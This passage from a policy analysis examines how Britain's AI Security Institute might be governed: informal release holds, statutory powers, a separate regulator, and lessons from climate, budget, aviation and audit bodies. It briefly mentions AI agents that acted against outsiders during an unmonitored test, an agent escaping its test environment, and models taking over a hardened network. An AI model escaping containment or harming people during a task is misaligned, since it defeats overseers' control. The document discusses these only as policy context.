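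The South African debate is about regulators with legal powers, so it is only indirect evidence about a testing institute. But it suggests that overlap depends mostly on how a government divides the work, whether or not it sets up a new body.

### A licence without a licensing law

If a government asks a developer to delay a model's release for an official review, and the developer could lose contracts or face new restrictions by refusing, the review works much like a licence, even though no law requires one.

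Licensing bodies normally have to follow rules that protect applicants. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines a licence to include any form of agency permission. An agency needs authority from Congress to require a licence. It must decide within a reasonable time and must promptly give reasons if it refuses. Before withdrawing a licence, it must normally give written notice and a chance to comply. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, and can overturn an arbitrary decision.

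British judges have developed similar principles. Officials must have a legal power to act, follow their published policy unless they have good reason not to, and give the applicant a fair hearing. The EU's Services Directive of 2006 goes further for the trades it covers, requiring authorities to publish their criteria and set a time limit in advance. If the authority misses the limit, the business generally counts as authorised.

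Drug approval is an example of these protections in practice. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it. If it rejects the drug, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can then request a hearing and eventually go to court.

When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 to hold back new models from British testers, nobody published criteria or a deadline, and there was no procedure for objecting. Byrne, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee, had already said in July that the United States had delayed British access to particular models in the preceding weeks. Ritchie complains that the British government had no say and no recourse when Washington restricted Anthropic's Fable.

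A developer that goes along with a request may also have nothing to challenge in court, because American judges review final agency actions and a request may not be one. A formal order might not protect it much more. When Congress rewrote the export control law in 2018, it exempted most decisions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the act's rules on judicial review.

An advisory body can behave like a licensing body, and judges may look at what its advice does in practice as well as its formal powers. In 1956, Rhode Island set up an advisory Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. It sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done about the books, and a large distributor stopped selling the listed titles. In *Bantam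 Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to forbid a sale. The courts have not settled how far the same protection covers the release of an AI model.

Officials have good reasons to act informally, but none of them requires an open-ended hold. A model that finds security flaws may need to be paused within days, while a formal rule can take years to write. Publishing detailed criteria could show attackers what the government fears most, and developers may prefer a private call to a public dispute. A government could still keep the technical findings secret while naming the official responsible, setting an end date for the hold and letting a security-cleared judge hear an objection. The EU's AI Act already gives developers some of these protections.

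So far as is publicly known, no institute has held up a release. If Maynard is right about the compressed testing window, developers' release dates have been limiting the British institute's tests. In the American cases, the pressure came from the White House. A testing body contributes to the problem by giving officials a review for developers to wait for, and the closer it is to those officials, the more easily they can use it this way.

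### Too little power, or power without law

Displacement of legislation and false assurance both arise when an institute has too little power. If it could block a release, ministers would have a weaker excuse for not legislating, and its decision to let a model through would be a real approval. Ministers' recorded answers are good evidence that they use the institute to resist calls for legislation, but the evidence that a law would otherwise exist is weak. The evidence that tests mislead the public is even weaker, and nobody seems to have measured what people think "tested by the AI Security Institute" means.

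Informal delay comes from the use of power that has no basis in law. The evidence that it happens is fairly strong, although most of it comes from unnamed officials. Nobody outside the governments and companies can say what harm the delays caused or prevented. Duplication can arise with or without legal powers, and most complaints about it are predictions.

A government could make displacement and false assurance less likely by quietly asking developers to hold back any model that worried its institute. Ministers could then use test results to stop a dangerous release. But developers would face a licensing system that Parliament or Congress had never approved.

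## Should an institute hold legal powers or advise a separate regulator?

British politicians and campaigners disagree about whether the AI Security Institute should run a licensing system for frontier AI if Parliament approved one. ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, wants to turn the institute into the regulator. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate regulator that draws on the institute's evidence. More modestly, Parliament could establish the institute in law without giving it any powers, or let it demand access to models and leave enforcement to others.

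On balance, the evidence favours creating a separate regulator and giving the institute its own right to see models. But a new regulator would take years to build, and Labour, which promised legislation in 2024, had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

### What became of the promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its planned laws, the new government said more vaguely that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quoted the manifesto promise and complained that no bill had followed.

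According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), press reports that summer suggested a bill that would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding. It would also turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, which government funds but which operates separately from a ministry.

In January 2025, UK ministers told a Commons committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary, that they would shortly consult on binding rules, and that they would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The statute was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so ministers were not offering it legal powers.

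The consultation on the government's AI bill never came. A witness from the Ada Lovelace Institute told a parliamentary committee that it was rumoured to have slipped into the new year, according to UK Parliament. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reported that 20 months had passed without a bill or a consultation. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, though it proposed "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under controlled conditions, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

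Ministers dropped the plan for a statutory footing more quietly. In February 2026 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether the plan still stood. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he replied that the institute's access to unreleased models was unparalleled and that he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform". He said he would keep the question under review. The statute had been meant to strengthen voluntary access, which by then seemed to be working without it. Seven months later the press reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from the institute.

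There had been no movement on a bill since Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, published that autumn. Peers instead proposed amending a cyber security bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

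### A legal existence without powers

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, made the fullest case for establishing the AI Security Institute in law without giving it regulatory powers. The think tank wanted the AI Security Institute to have operational freedom and little political control, like a national measurement laboratory. The institute would develop tests and standards, and would monitor and publicly report whether developers complied with the rules, but would not enforce them. The statute would also let it share information with sector regulators and the public for defined purposes. The medical devices regulator in the hypothetical infusion pump case could then have seen the report.

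The Tony Blair Institute's model was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data and is legally independent of the health department, while the Information Commissioner handles enforcement. The think tank also pointed to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which never got the legal independence ministers had planned for it and, in the think tank's view, became less effective as a result.

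Such a statute would cost little, developers would have little reason to oppose it, and Parliament could pass it quickly. It would help most when the institute had unwelcome findings to publish. The White House removed the American centre's director in days and reportedly halted its assessments, without needing a vote for either. A British act could fix the directors' terms and give them the final say over publication. A government with a majority could still repeal the act, but it would have to do so in public.

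Legal independence might distance the institute from the people who make decisions. Its chief technology officer has also advised the Prime Minister, and Burnham spoke to the institute in the days before he announced his cabinet committee. Both might be harder to arrange if the institute were legally independent. A statute also doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. NICE had real force before it had its own act, because ministers needed its answers.

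### A legal right to see the model

A right of access would directly address what went wrong in autumn 2026, and the institute could hold it in reserve while continuing to make voluntary agreements.

Parliament has already given a similar power to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which cannot punish anyone for what it finds. Since October 2023 it has been able to enter NHS premises, take documents and require staff to answer questions, and obstructing it is an offence. The NTSB's subpoenas work similarly, and airlines still cooperate with its investigators.

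AI developers are harder to compel. A British access law would have most force against Google DeepMind, since many of the Gemini teams work in London, but no public record suggests that Google has been the uncooperative one. American companies could keep a model off the British market or follow an order from Washington. The Tony Blair Institute added that if Britain demanded very deep access, other governments might do the same, and each extra copy or connection would put companies' secrets at greater risk. It suggested that Britain should not repeat safety tests already done in another country that had signed the Bletchley Declaration. That would save effort but make Britain dependent on testers whose results it might not be allowed to see.

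Compulsion may also fail to get testers all the help they need. A court can order a company to hand over a document or a login, but testers need engineers who will switch off safeguards, explain odd results and mention recent experiments that went badly. A company that complies under protest can withhold that help. An access power is therefore most useful as a threat that keeps a voluntary agreement going.

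### The institute as regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would go much further and make the AI Security Institute the regulator, while keeping it under the science department. Developers would need a licence from it to train any model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Data centres and cloud providers would need a second licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. The regulator would also ban some capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems.

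The best argument for giving an institute legal powers is that the person who finds a danger could also stop it. Testers would not have to report through a ministry to a regulator that might lack the staff to understand their findings. Britain would also not have to recruit a second set of specialists, who are scarce. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is an obvious precedent, because it both judges the evidence on a drug and licenses it. According to Computer Weekly, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made the comparison with medicines when regulators gave evidence, saying that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator.

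Some of the proposal's details would cause problems. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ calculations a second would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ calculations (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds), so the regulator would be licensing many facilities that could not train a frontier model alone in a useful time. The ban on AI that improves AI would cover ordinary practice at the leading developers. Most frontier development happens outside Britain, where a British licence has no force.

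ControlAI says that the government had already promised to move the institute "from advisory to statutory body". It had, but ministers intended a statutory body that would run voluntary tests, with far less power than a licensing authority.

ControlAI has since drafted a narrower measure, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill in September 2026. It would prohibit "artificial superintelligence", defined as a system that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a prohibition, according to TechRadar's *British lawmakers are finally getting serious about AI regulation*. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one had none when Mondaq reported that its second reading was due on 13 November.

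The institute's own record raises a more serious objection, because nobody was actively monitoring the July 2026 test in which agents acted against outsiders. A regulator of frontier AI would surely set rules on containing agents during tests. If the institute were that regulator, it would write the rules, run some of the country's riskiest tests and investigate itself when one went wrong. A separate regulator could hold the institute to the same standard as OpenAI or Anthropic.

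### A separate regulator, and the two parliamentary reports

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes that ministers decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the result. The regulator could order independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control, according to SCL. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

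Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development that would work from broad principles instead of detailed rules. In 2024, the Tony Blair Institute thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary, but saw no urgency because it considered the risks from models of the time limited. That reasoning is now outdated, since the safety institute's tests show models taking over a hardened company network that had no human defenders.

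The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a regulator in September 2026, but for different reasons. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people who cannot challenge a decision because they do not know AI made it. It wanted one body to oversee AI across the whole economy, with power to write codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Under its proposals, high-risk systems might need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026).

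The existing regulators were less enthusiastic. Computer Weekly reported that they preferred a body that would coordinate them, and argued that AI is too general a technology for a single super-regulator. This is a good argument against a regulator for every use of AI, which would know less about mortgages than the Financial Conduct Authority does. It is much weaker against a regulator for a handful of frontier developers, because no existing regulator supervises them as frontier developers.

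Onwurah had asked Narayan in February whether the government had completed the review of gaps in AI regulation that MPs requested in 2023. Narayan said that he had not seen a single review covering all of AI, and that ministers looked for gaps harm by harm. The November report lists ten gaps, at least for the most powerful systems. Matching each gap to a body takes some inference.

| Gap | Who would close it | What the AI Security Institute could add |
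|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers | Evidence of what models can do |
| No legal power to access models | Regulator, or the institute itself | The tests |
| No independent check of safety claims | Regulator | Some of the checks |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Regulator | Methods for isolating agents |
| No compulsory assessment before high-risk release | Regulator | Standards for the assessment |
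| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Regulator | Analysis of the reports |
| No power to halt unsafe development or release | Regulator | The technical case for halting |
| Too few safeguards for models that cannot be recalled | Regulator | Tests before anyone can copy the model |
| Unclear liability and redress | Parliament and the courts | Expert evidence |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Parliament | Little |

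Putting the institute on a statutory footing would not by itself close any of these gaps, and giving it an access power would close one. A regulator could close seven, whether or not the institute was that regulator. The other three depend on ministers and Parliament under any design, so they are not a reason to prefer one over another.

The government seems not to have replied formally to either report by early December. Departments normally answer select committees within two months, so the reply to the November report would be due in January 2027. Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November is the best guide to what it might say. He called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, and for developers to report incidents quickly, which would both address gaps the committee listed. But he wants to secure these measures through international agreement, and the committee had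 warned ministers not to let the search for one delay protection at home. 10 Downing Street's account of the hearing does not mention an AI bill. It does mention the cyber security bill, which would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, but that bill mainly covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, not the companies whose AI agents might carry out the attacks.

### Whether developers would tell a regulator less

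The Tony Blair Institute argued that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator because it would lose developers' trust. This assumes that people tell an investigator more than they tell an enforcer, and aviation offers good evidence that they do. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier and had told their own company, but the warning did not reach TWA.

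The FAA responded in 1975 with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in about two million reports.

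The pilots, however, were individuals protecting their careers, while frontier developers are companies with lawyers. Companies give enforcers a lot of information when they need something in return. A drug company hands its trial data to the FDA because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given models to the American centre, although its parent department can restrict exports and did so in June 2026. Contributors to the Tony Blair Institute's paper included staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The paper says that contributing did not imply endorsement, but such companies would rather deal with a tester than a regulator.

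The argument is strongest for an engineer who knows that an agent escaped its test environment and that nobody recorded it. According to SCL, the Commons committee heard that contracts and financial penalties discourage developers' employees from speaking up. Anonymity and protection from reprisals would probably help that engineer more than whether the institute is a regulator or an adviser.

Whether Britain should accept less candour from developers depends on how much enforcement it would gain in return. Suppose a developer knows of ten serious weaknesses. It tells an adviser about eight and fixes four of them. A regulator could force it to fix 90% of whatever it disclosed, so more would get fixed under the regulator as long as the developer disclosed at least five. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they suggest that the loss of trust would have to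 be large to outweigh the power to compel fixes. An institute that runs its own tests would also find some of the weaknesses without being told.

British hospitals may soon provide better evidence on whether testers should be separate from enforcers. The law generally forbids the Health Services Safety Investigations Body from passing on what staff tell its investigators. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and ministers agreed. If the move goes ahead and staff keep talking to investigators, the case for separation will look weaker.

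Separating the institute from the regulator also has a drawback. If the institute could share nothing with the regulator, its findings would go no further than they do today. The draft American AI Security and Innovation Act would impose this kind of separation. A British law could instead protect what employees say about their own mistakes, while requiring the institute to give the regulator its test findings about dangerous models.

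### Whether anyone would listen to a body without sanctions

The Tony Blair Institute acknowledges the main argument against its own preference, that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. The British record is somewhat better, as OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safeguards after the AI Security Institute's reports. But those fixes were fairly cheap and improved the products. No published account describes a developer postponing a profitable release because the institute advised it to, which would be a harder test.

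The NTSB is better evidence for an adviser working alongside a regulator than for an adviser alone, because its aviation recommendations usually go to the FAA, which can order an airline to act. The British institute has no equivalent of the FAA, because no British official has the legal power to block a model's release.

A separate regulator would fill that role, but it would need enough specialists of its own to know when the institute was wrong. The EU's AI Office has struggled to hire such people even though it has a law to enforce. Britain would have two public bodies competing for them.

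Setting up a regulator would also take time. Ministers published their first plans for what became the Online Safety Act in April 2019, and Ofcom could not enforce the first of the main duties until March 2025. A regulator for a few companies should be quicker to set up than one for most of the internet, but the committee's timetable would not produce a bill before the next session. To cover the gap, the Tony Blair Institute suggested letting ministers penalise developers on the safety institute's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. It also mentioned penalties other than fines, such as cutting a company off from government contracts or from national resources such as UK Biobank, a large store of health data. These might influence a developer that could easily absorb a fine, but a minister who wanted the company to build a data centre in Britain would be tempted not to use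 them.

### Private auditors in place of public ones

American legislators have been more interested in licensing private firms to do the checking. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal centre would license independent verification organisations to audit developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits from people harmed by those models. Illinois legislators also turned to private auditors in SB 315.

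The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it.

Private auditors can pay market salaries and expand quickly, and several can compete to develop better tests. The Tony Blair Institute thought that private firms should do much of the routine evaluation, and the Commons committee hopes that Britain can export the service. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules that include independent assessments, according to TechRadar, which notes that rich companies can absorb the cost more easily than small rivals. Dario Amodei's November essay on AI legislation included auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

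An auditor usually depends on the company it audits for its next contract. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

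For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. AI auditors have much the same incentives, although smoke is easier to measure than a model's ability to help a terrorist, and an AI auditor could be wrong without being dishonest.

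The experiment also suggests that a public tester could repeat a sample of the private audits. If an AI institute rechecked one audit in ten, an auditor who wrongly passed ten models would have about a 65% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This would need far fewer staff than testing every model, though the testers would have to be at least as good as the auditors.

The American proposals differ in how much room they leave for a public body to recheck auditors' work. As the licensing body, the federal centre would have to judge auditors' competence, and rechecking their work would be the natural way to do it. The centre has perhaps a few dozen people and would need many more. California and Illinois cannot give duties to a federal agency, so their officials would need their own technical help, perhaps from a state programme like New York's. Under the White House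 accord, companies choose their own auditors, and a public tester would see only the audits that a company or its auditor chose to share.

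## What makes governments and companies act on advice they may ignore?

Ministers and companies are most likely to follow advice when they would have to reject it publicly and outsiders could penalise them for doing so. Since 2008, British ministers who reject advice from the Climate Change Committee have had to do so publicly, yet they turned down nearly half of its recommendations between 2009 and 2020. Ministers who bypass the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which assesses the government's financial plans, also risk a reaction from investors. When a chancellor did so in September 2022, investors sold British government debt, and he lost his job three weeks later.

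The AI Security Institute has neither advantage so far. Ministers decline to say which developers have withheld a model, and no insurer, court or public buyer appears to have penalised a developer for ignoring the institute.

### The Climate Change Committee and the duty to respond

The Climate Change Act 2008 set up the Committee on Climate Change to advise on carbon budgets, which cap Britain's emissions over five-year periods. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, had wanted independent experts to set the targets, but the government kept that decision, according to Carbon Brief. The act's section *Consultation on carbon budgets* requires the minister to take the committee's advice into account before setting a budget and to publish reasons for choosing a different level. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the minister must respond there by 15 October,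 under the part headed *The Committee on Climate Change*.

Governments have closely followed the Climate Change Committee's advice on distant targets. In 2021 ministers adopted its recommended carbon budget for 2033 to 2037 in full, according to the committee's *Sixth Carbon Budget* (2021). On 24 June 2026 Parliament passed the budget the committee had advised for 2038 to 2042, a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). Most of the ministers who set these targets will have left office before the targets fall due.

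The committee's yearly recommendations require money or regulation much sooner, and they have fared worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, classified the government's written replies from 2009 to 2020. Ministers replied to 592 of about 700 recommendations, leaving more than 100 unanswered despite a legal duty to respond. They accepted 23% of those they answered, nearly always only in part. They rejected 47% of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal reply to another 31%, according to *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), a briefing from CAST, a research centre that contributed to the study.

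Recommendations on cutting emissions were over four times more likely to succeed if they covered several sectors instead of one. Those on adapting to climate change were nearly five times more likely to succeed if the committee had made them before. Ministers were less willing to accept recommendations with numerical targets, which is awkward for an adviser because those recommendations are easier to check.

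Written replies are an imperfect measure of whether governments act on advice, because a minister can accept a recommendation and do nothing, or reject it and later adopt something similar. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) assesses action instead. Of 43 priority recommendations from the previous year, it found good progress on eight, moderate on 13, insufficient on 17 and none on four, and considered one too recent to judge. The government had bought a record amount of renewable power, for example, but had no long-term plan for heating public buildings without fossil fuels. About half the recommendations had made good or moderate progress within a year, though the committee was grading the response to its own advice.

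### How the advice reached a court

In October 2021 the UK government published a Net Zero Strategy. Officials had told the minister who approved it that the policies they could quantify would deliver 95% of the cuts needed for 2033 to 2037. They had not told him how much each policy would contribute, or which measures would close the remaining 5%. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the strategy in court.

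The High Court (2022) ruled that the minister could not lawfully approve the strategy without this information. The judge wrote that the court should give "considerable weight" to two statements by the committee. The committee had advised in 2020 that the government's plans should contain quantified policies, and had complained in 2021 that the strategy did not quantify each policy. It had otherwise praised the strategy and thought it met the act's requirements. The judge relied on the committee's expertise about what a credible plan contains, but decided the law for himself. He also rejected the campaigners' wider argument that quantified policies had to deliver the whole cut. The government published a replacement plan in 2023, which the High Court also found unlawful in 2024.

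The campaigners could use the advice because the act also requires the minister to prepare policies that will enable Britain to meet its carbon budgets. No British minister has a comparable duty on frontier AI, so a court would have nothing to enforce even if the AI Security Institute published a damning report. Denmark's climate council was thought to have had little influence partly because the country's climate commitments came from agreements between political parties, according to ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses*.

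Members of Parliament have also used the committee's advice to hold the government to account. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) documents this use and found little evidence that ministers used the advice merely to justify decisions they had already made. But the Conservatives, who accepted the committee's advice in government in 2021, now promise to ditch net zero policies, as does Reform UK (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*). A government's duty to respond to advice gives the adviser little leverage when the government's voters approve of rejecting that advice.

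### The budget without a forecast

Parliament gave the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) a legal basis in 2011. The OBR publishes at least two forecasts a year, which the Treasury adopts. It also judges whether the chancellor's plans meet the government's fiscal rules, but it cannot stop a tax cut.

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been chancellor for 17 days, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, funded by borrowing. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it, but he went ahead without an updated forecast. The law allowed this because it let the chancellor choose when to commission forecasts.

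The pound fell to a record low of about $1.03 the following Monday. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5% within days. Pension funds that had borrowed against such bonds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, and on 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds. The Prime Minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

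The missing forecast was only one cause of the fall in bond prices. Investors were also reacting to the size of the borrowing and to rising interest rates worldwide, and Bank of England staff later attributed at least half of the fall to the pension funds' forced sales. Still, investors were used to seeing a forecast with a major tax announcement, and its absence gave them reason to suspect that the numbers were bad.

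The *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* (2024) closed the gap. Ministers must now request an assessment before making a fiscally significant announcement, and the OBR can produce one without a request. If the OBR thinks a significant measure has bypassed it, it must tell the Commons Treasury Committee and prepare costings as soon as it reasonably can, according to the tax website Ross Martin. The threshold is 1% of GDP in any year, or roughly £30 billion, and temporary emergency measures are exempt, according to RegFollower. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have crossed that threshold. A chancellor can still go ahead with a reckless budget, but keeping the independent figures from investors is now much harder.

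### When refusing advice becomes expensive

The expected cost of ignoring advice is p × q × L, where p is the chance that the refusal becomes public, q is the chance that an audience then punishes it, and L is the damage if it does. Suppose, using invented figures, that following an institute's advice would cost a developer $10 million in delay, and that punishment would cost it $200 million. If the refusal has a 5% chance of becoming public and the audience then has a 40% chance of punishing it, ignoring the advice has an expected cost of $4 million, so the developer ignores it. If refusals are always public, the expected cost rises to $80 million and the developer follows the advice. But if the chance of punishment is only 2%, the expected cost is $4 million even when refusals are always public.

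Few people read the government's replies to the Climate Change Committee's yearly recommendations, and fewer change their vote over them. By contrast, people with their own money at stake read the Office for Budget Responsibility's figures immediately.

Investors also noticed in 2022 that the forecast was missing, because they expected one. Outsiders cannot tell when the AI Security Institute has not tested a model unless the institute publishes a list of released models showing which ones it tested and for how long. Such a list would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, though it would in effect name the developers that had refused access.

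### Who could punish a developer

Public purchasers can influence companies most directly, and NICE influenced drug companies through one. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers on some contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic computer security. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance, although careful organisations are probably more likely to get the certificate. Ministers could similarly require any developer that sells a model to the health service to show that the AI Security Institute has tested that version. A developer with customers worldwide might give up a small British contract instead. Purchasing rules can also serve political ends. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that met a test of "ideological neutrality".

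Insurers have led companies to have their products tested for safety before. In 1894 American insurers began paying for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they covered. Manufacturers submitted their products voluntarily because insurers and shops came to expect the laboratory's mark. In 2025 the Toronto firm Armilla started selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly, and it assesses a tool before covering it. Other insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies, which could lead business customers to demand better evidence of safety from developers. But insurers set prices from past claims, which are little help in pricing a catastrophe that has never happened, and no insurer is known to base its prices on a government institute's tests.

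Investors are less likely to react to an AI institute's findings than bond investors were to the missing forecast in 2022. The missing forecast directly affected the value of their bonds, whereas a safety finding would affect a developer's value mainly if investors expected it to lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a ban. Investors may also overlook problems at a successful company. Companies listed in London have to follow a governance code or explain why they do not, and *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) found that investors tended to tolerate departures from the code when a company's shares were doing well. A fast-growing AI developer could expect the same tolerance.

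Sector regulators could act on an institute's finding by restricting how hospitals or banks use a model. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 goes a little further by letting the Treasury designate suppliers that the financial system depends on, and the financial regulators can then set rules for them. A large AI company could qualify. The rules would help if an institute found that a model used by many banks failed under attack, but not if it found that the model could help someone make a weapon.

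Courts could use an institute's private warning as evidence that a developer knew about a danger before it harmed someone, though no court is known to have done so. Congress barred the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages so that the board's work would not become a contest over who should pay. An AI institute would face the same choice over whether its reports can be used in court, because if they can, a developer's lawyers will tell its engineers to say less to testers.

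### Design choices that need no enforcement powers

Averchenkova et al. (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, concluded that advisory bodies need a clear statutory mandate, strong leadership, adequate resources and enough power to hold the government to account. An AI safety institute can have much of this without any power over companies.

| Choice | Step to influence it protects | Main cost |
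|---|---|---|
| Right to publish without clearance | Delivery | Developers may share less |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Finding and delivery | A poor leader is hard to remove |
| Multi-year budget | Access and finding | Ministers lose a check on poor work |
| Special pay | Finding | Regulators may lose specialists |
| Agreements with sector regulators | Delivery and decision | Developers may fear enforcement |
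| Tools that others depend on | Finding | Upkeep takes staff from testing |

The best evidence for giving an institute the right to publish comes from software security. Project Zero, a team of researchers at Google, tells a software maker about a flaw and normally publishes the details after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. In 2020 Google reported that makers had fixed about 98% of the flaws within the deadline. The team has no authority over these companies, some of which are Google's rivals. But it can examine most products without permission, whereas developers might stop sharing unreleased models with an AI institute that had the same policy. After 90 days, the institute could instead publish only that it had found a serious weakness and whether the developer had fixed it, without describing how to exploit it.

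A body that publishes independently is also responsible for its mistakes. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally let people read its budget forecast before the chancellor's speech, and its chair resigned within days.

Fixed terms work best when somebody other than the minister has a say in dismissals. The chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair. In September 2022 Kwarteng removed the Treasury's most senior official within days of becoming chancellor, but he could not have removed the OBR's chair without that consent. A protected post is of little use if nobody fills it, and the Climate Change Committee had only an interim chair for about two years from 2023. Researchers had warned in 2018 that delays in recruiting experts and a loss of funding could undermine the committee (Research Professional News, 2018).

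A multi-year budget lets an institute sign long contracts for computing power, build tests that take many months, and issue an unwelcome report without putting next year's money at risk. The British institute's £240 million over four years does this fairly well. If DSIT spreads the money evenly and prices rise by 3% a year, the £60 million for the fourth year will buy what about £55 million buys in the first. Testing may also become more expensive, because agents now work on a single task for many hours. A new government can still revise the budget.

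Higher pay seems to improve recruitment. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican development programme that offered different salaries at randomly chosen recruitment sites. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on tests, had earned more before, and were no less motivated by public service. The jobs were in community development, and no ministry can match a leading AI developer's pay, so the result supports paying more but doesn't show that it would be enough. Ministers could limit the harm to regulators by letting them use the same pay scale for their own AI specialists, or by lending them the institute's staff.

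An agreement with a sector regulator has to settle what the regulator may do with what it learns. In 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre signed one with the Information Commissioner, who can fine companies for losing personal data. The centre promised to get a company's consent before passing on anything the company had told it in confidence about an attack. The commissioner promised to look at how firms that cooperated with the centre could get lower fines. Companies under attack therefore have a reason to call the centre. The AI Security Institute could reach a similar agreement without waiting for a new law. Such agreements are usually not legally binding, so a regulator could ignore the institute's results. A duty to respond within a fixed time would deal with that, although the 90 days that the NTSB allows would be too long for a model already on sale.

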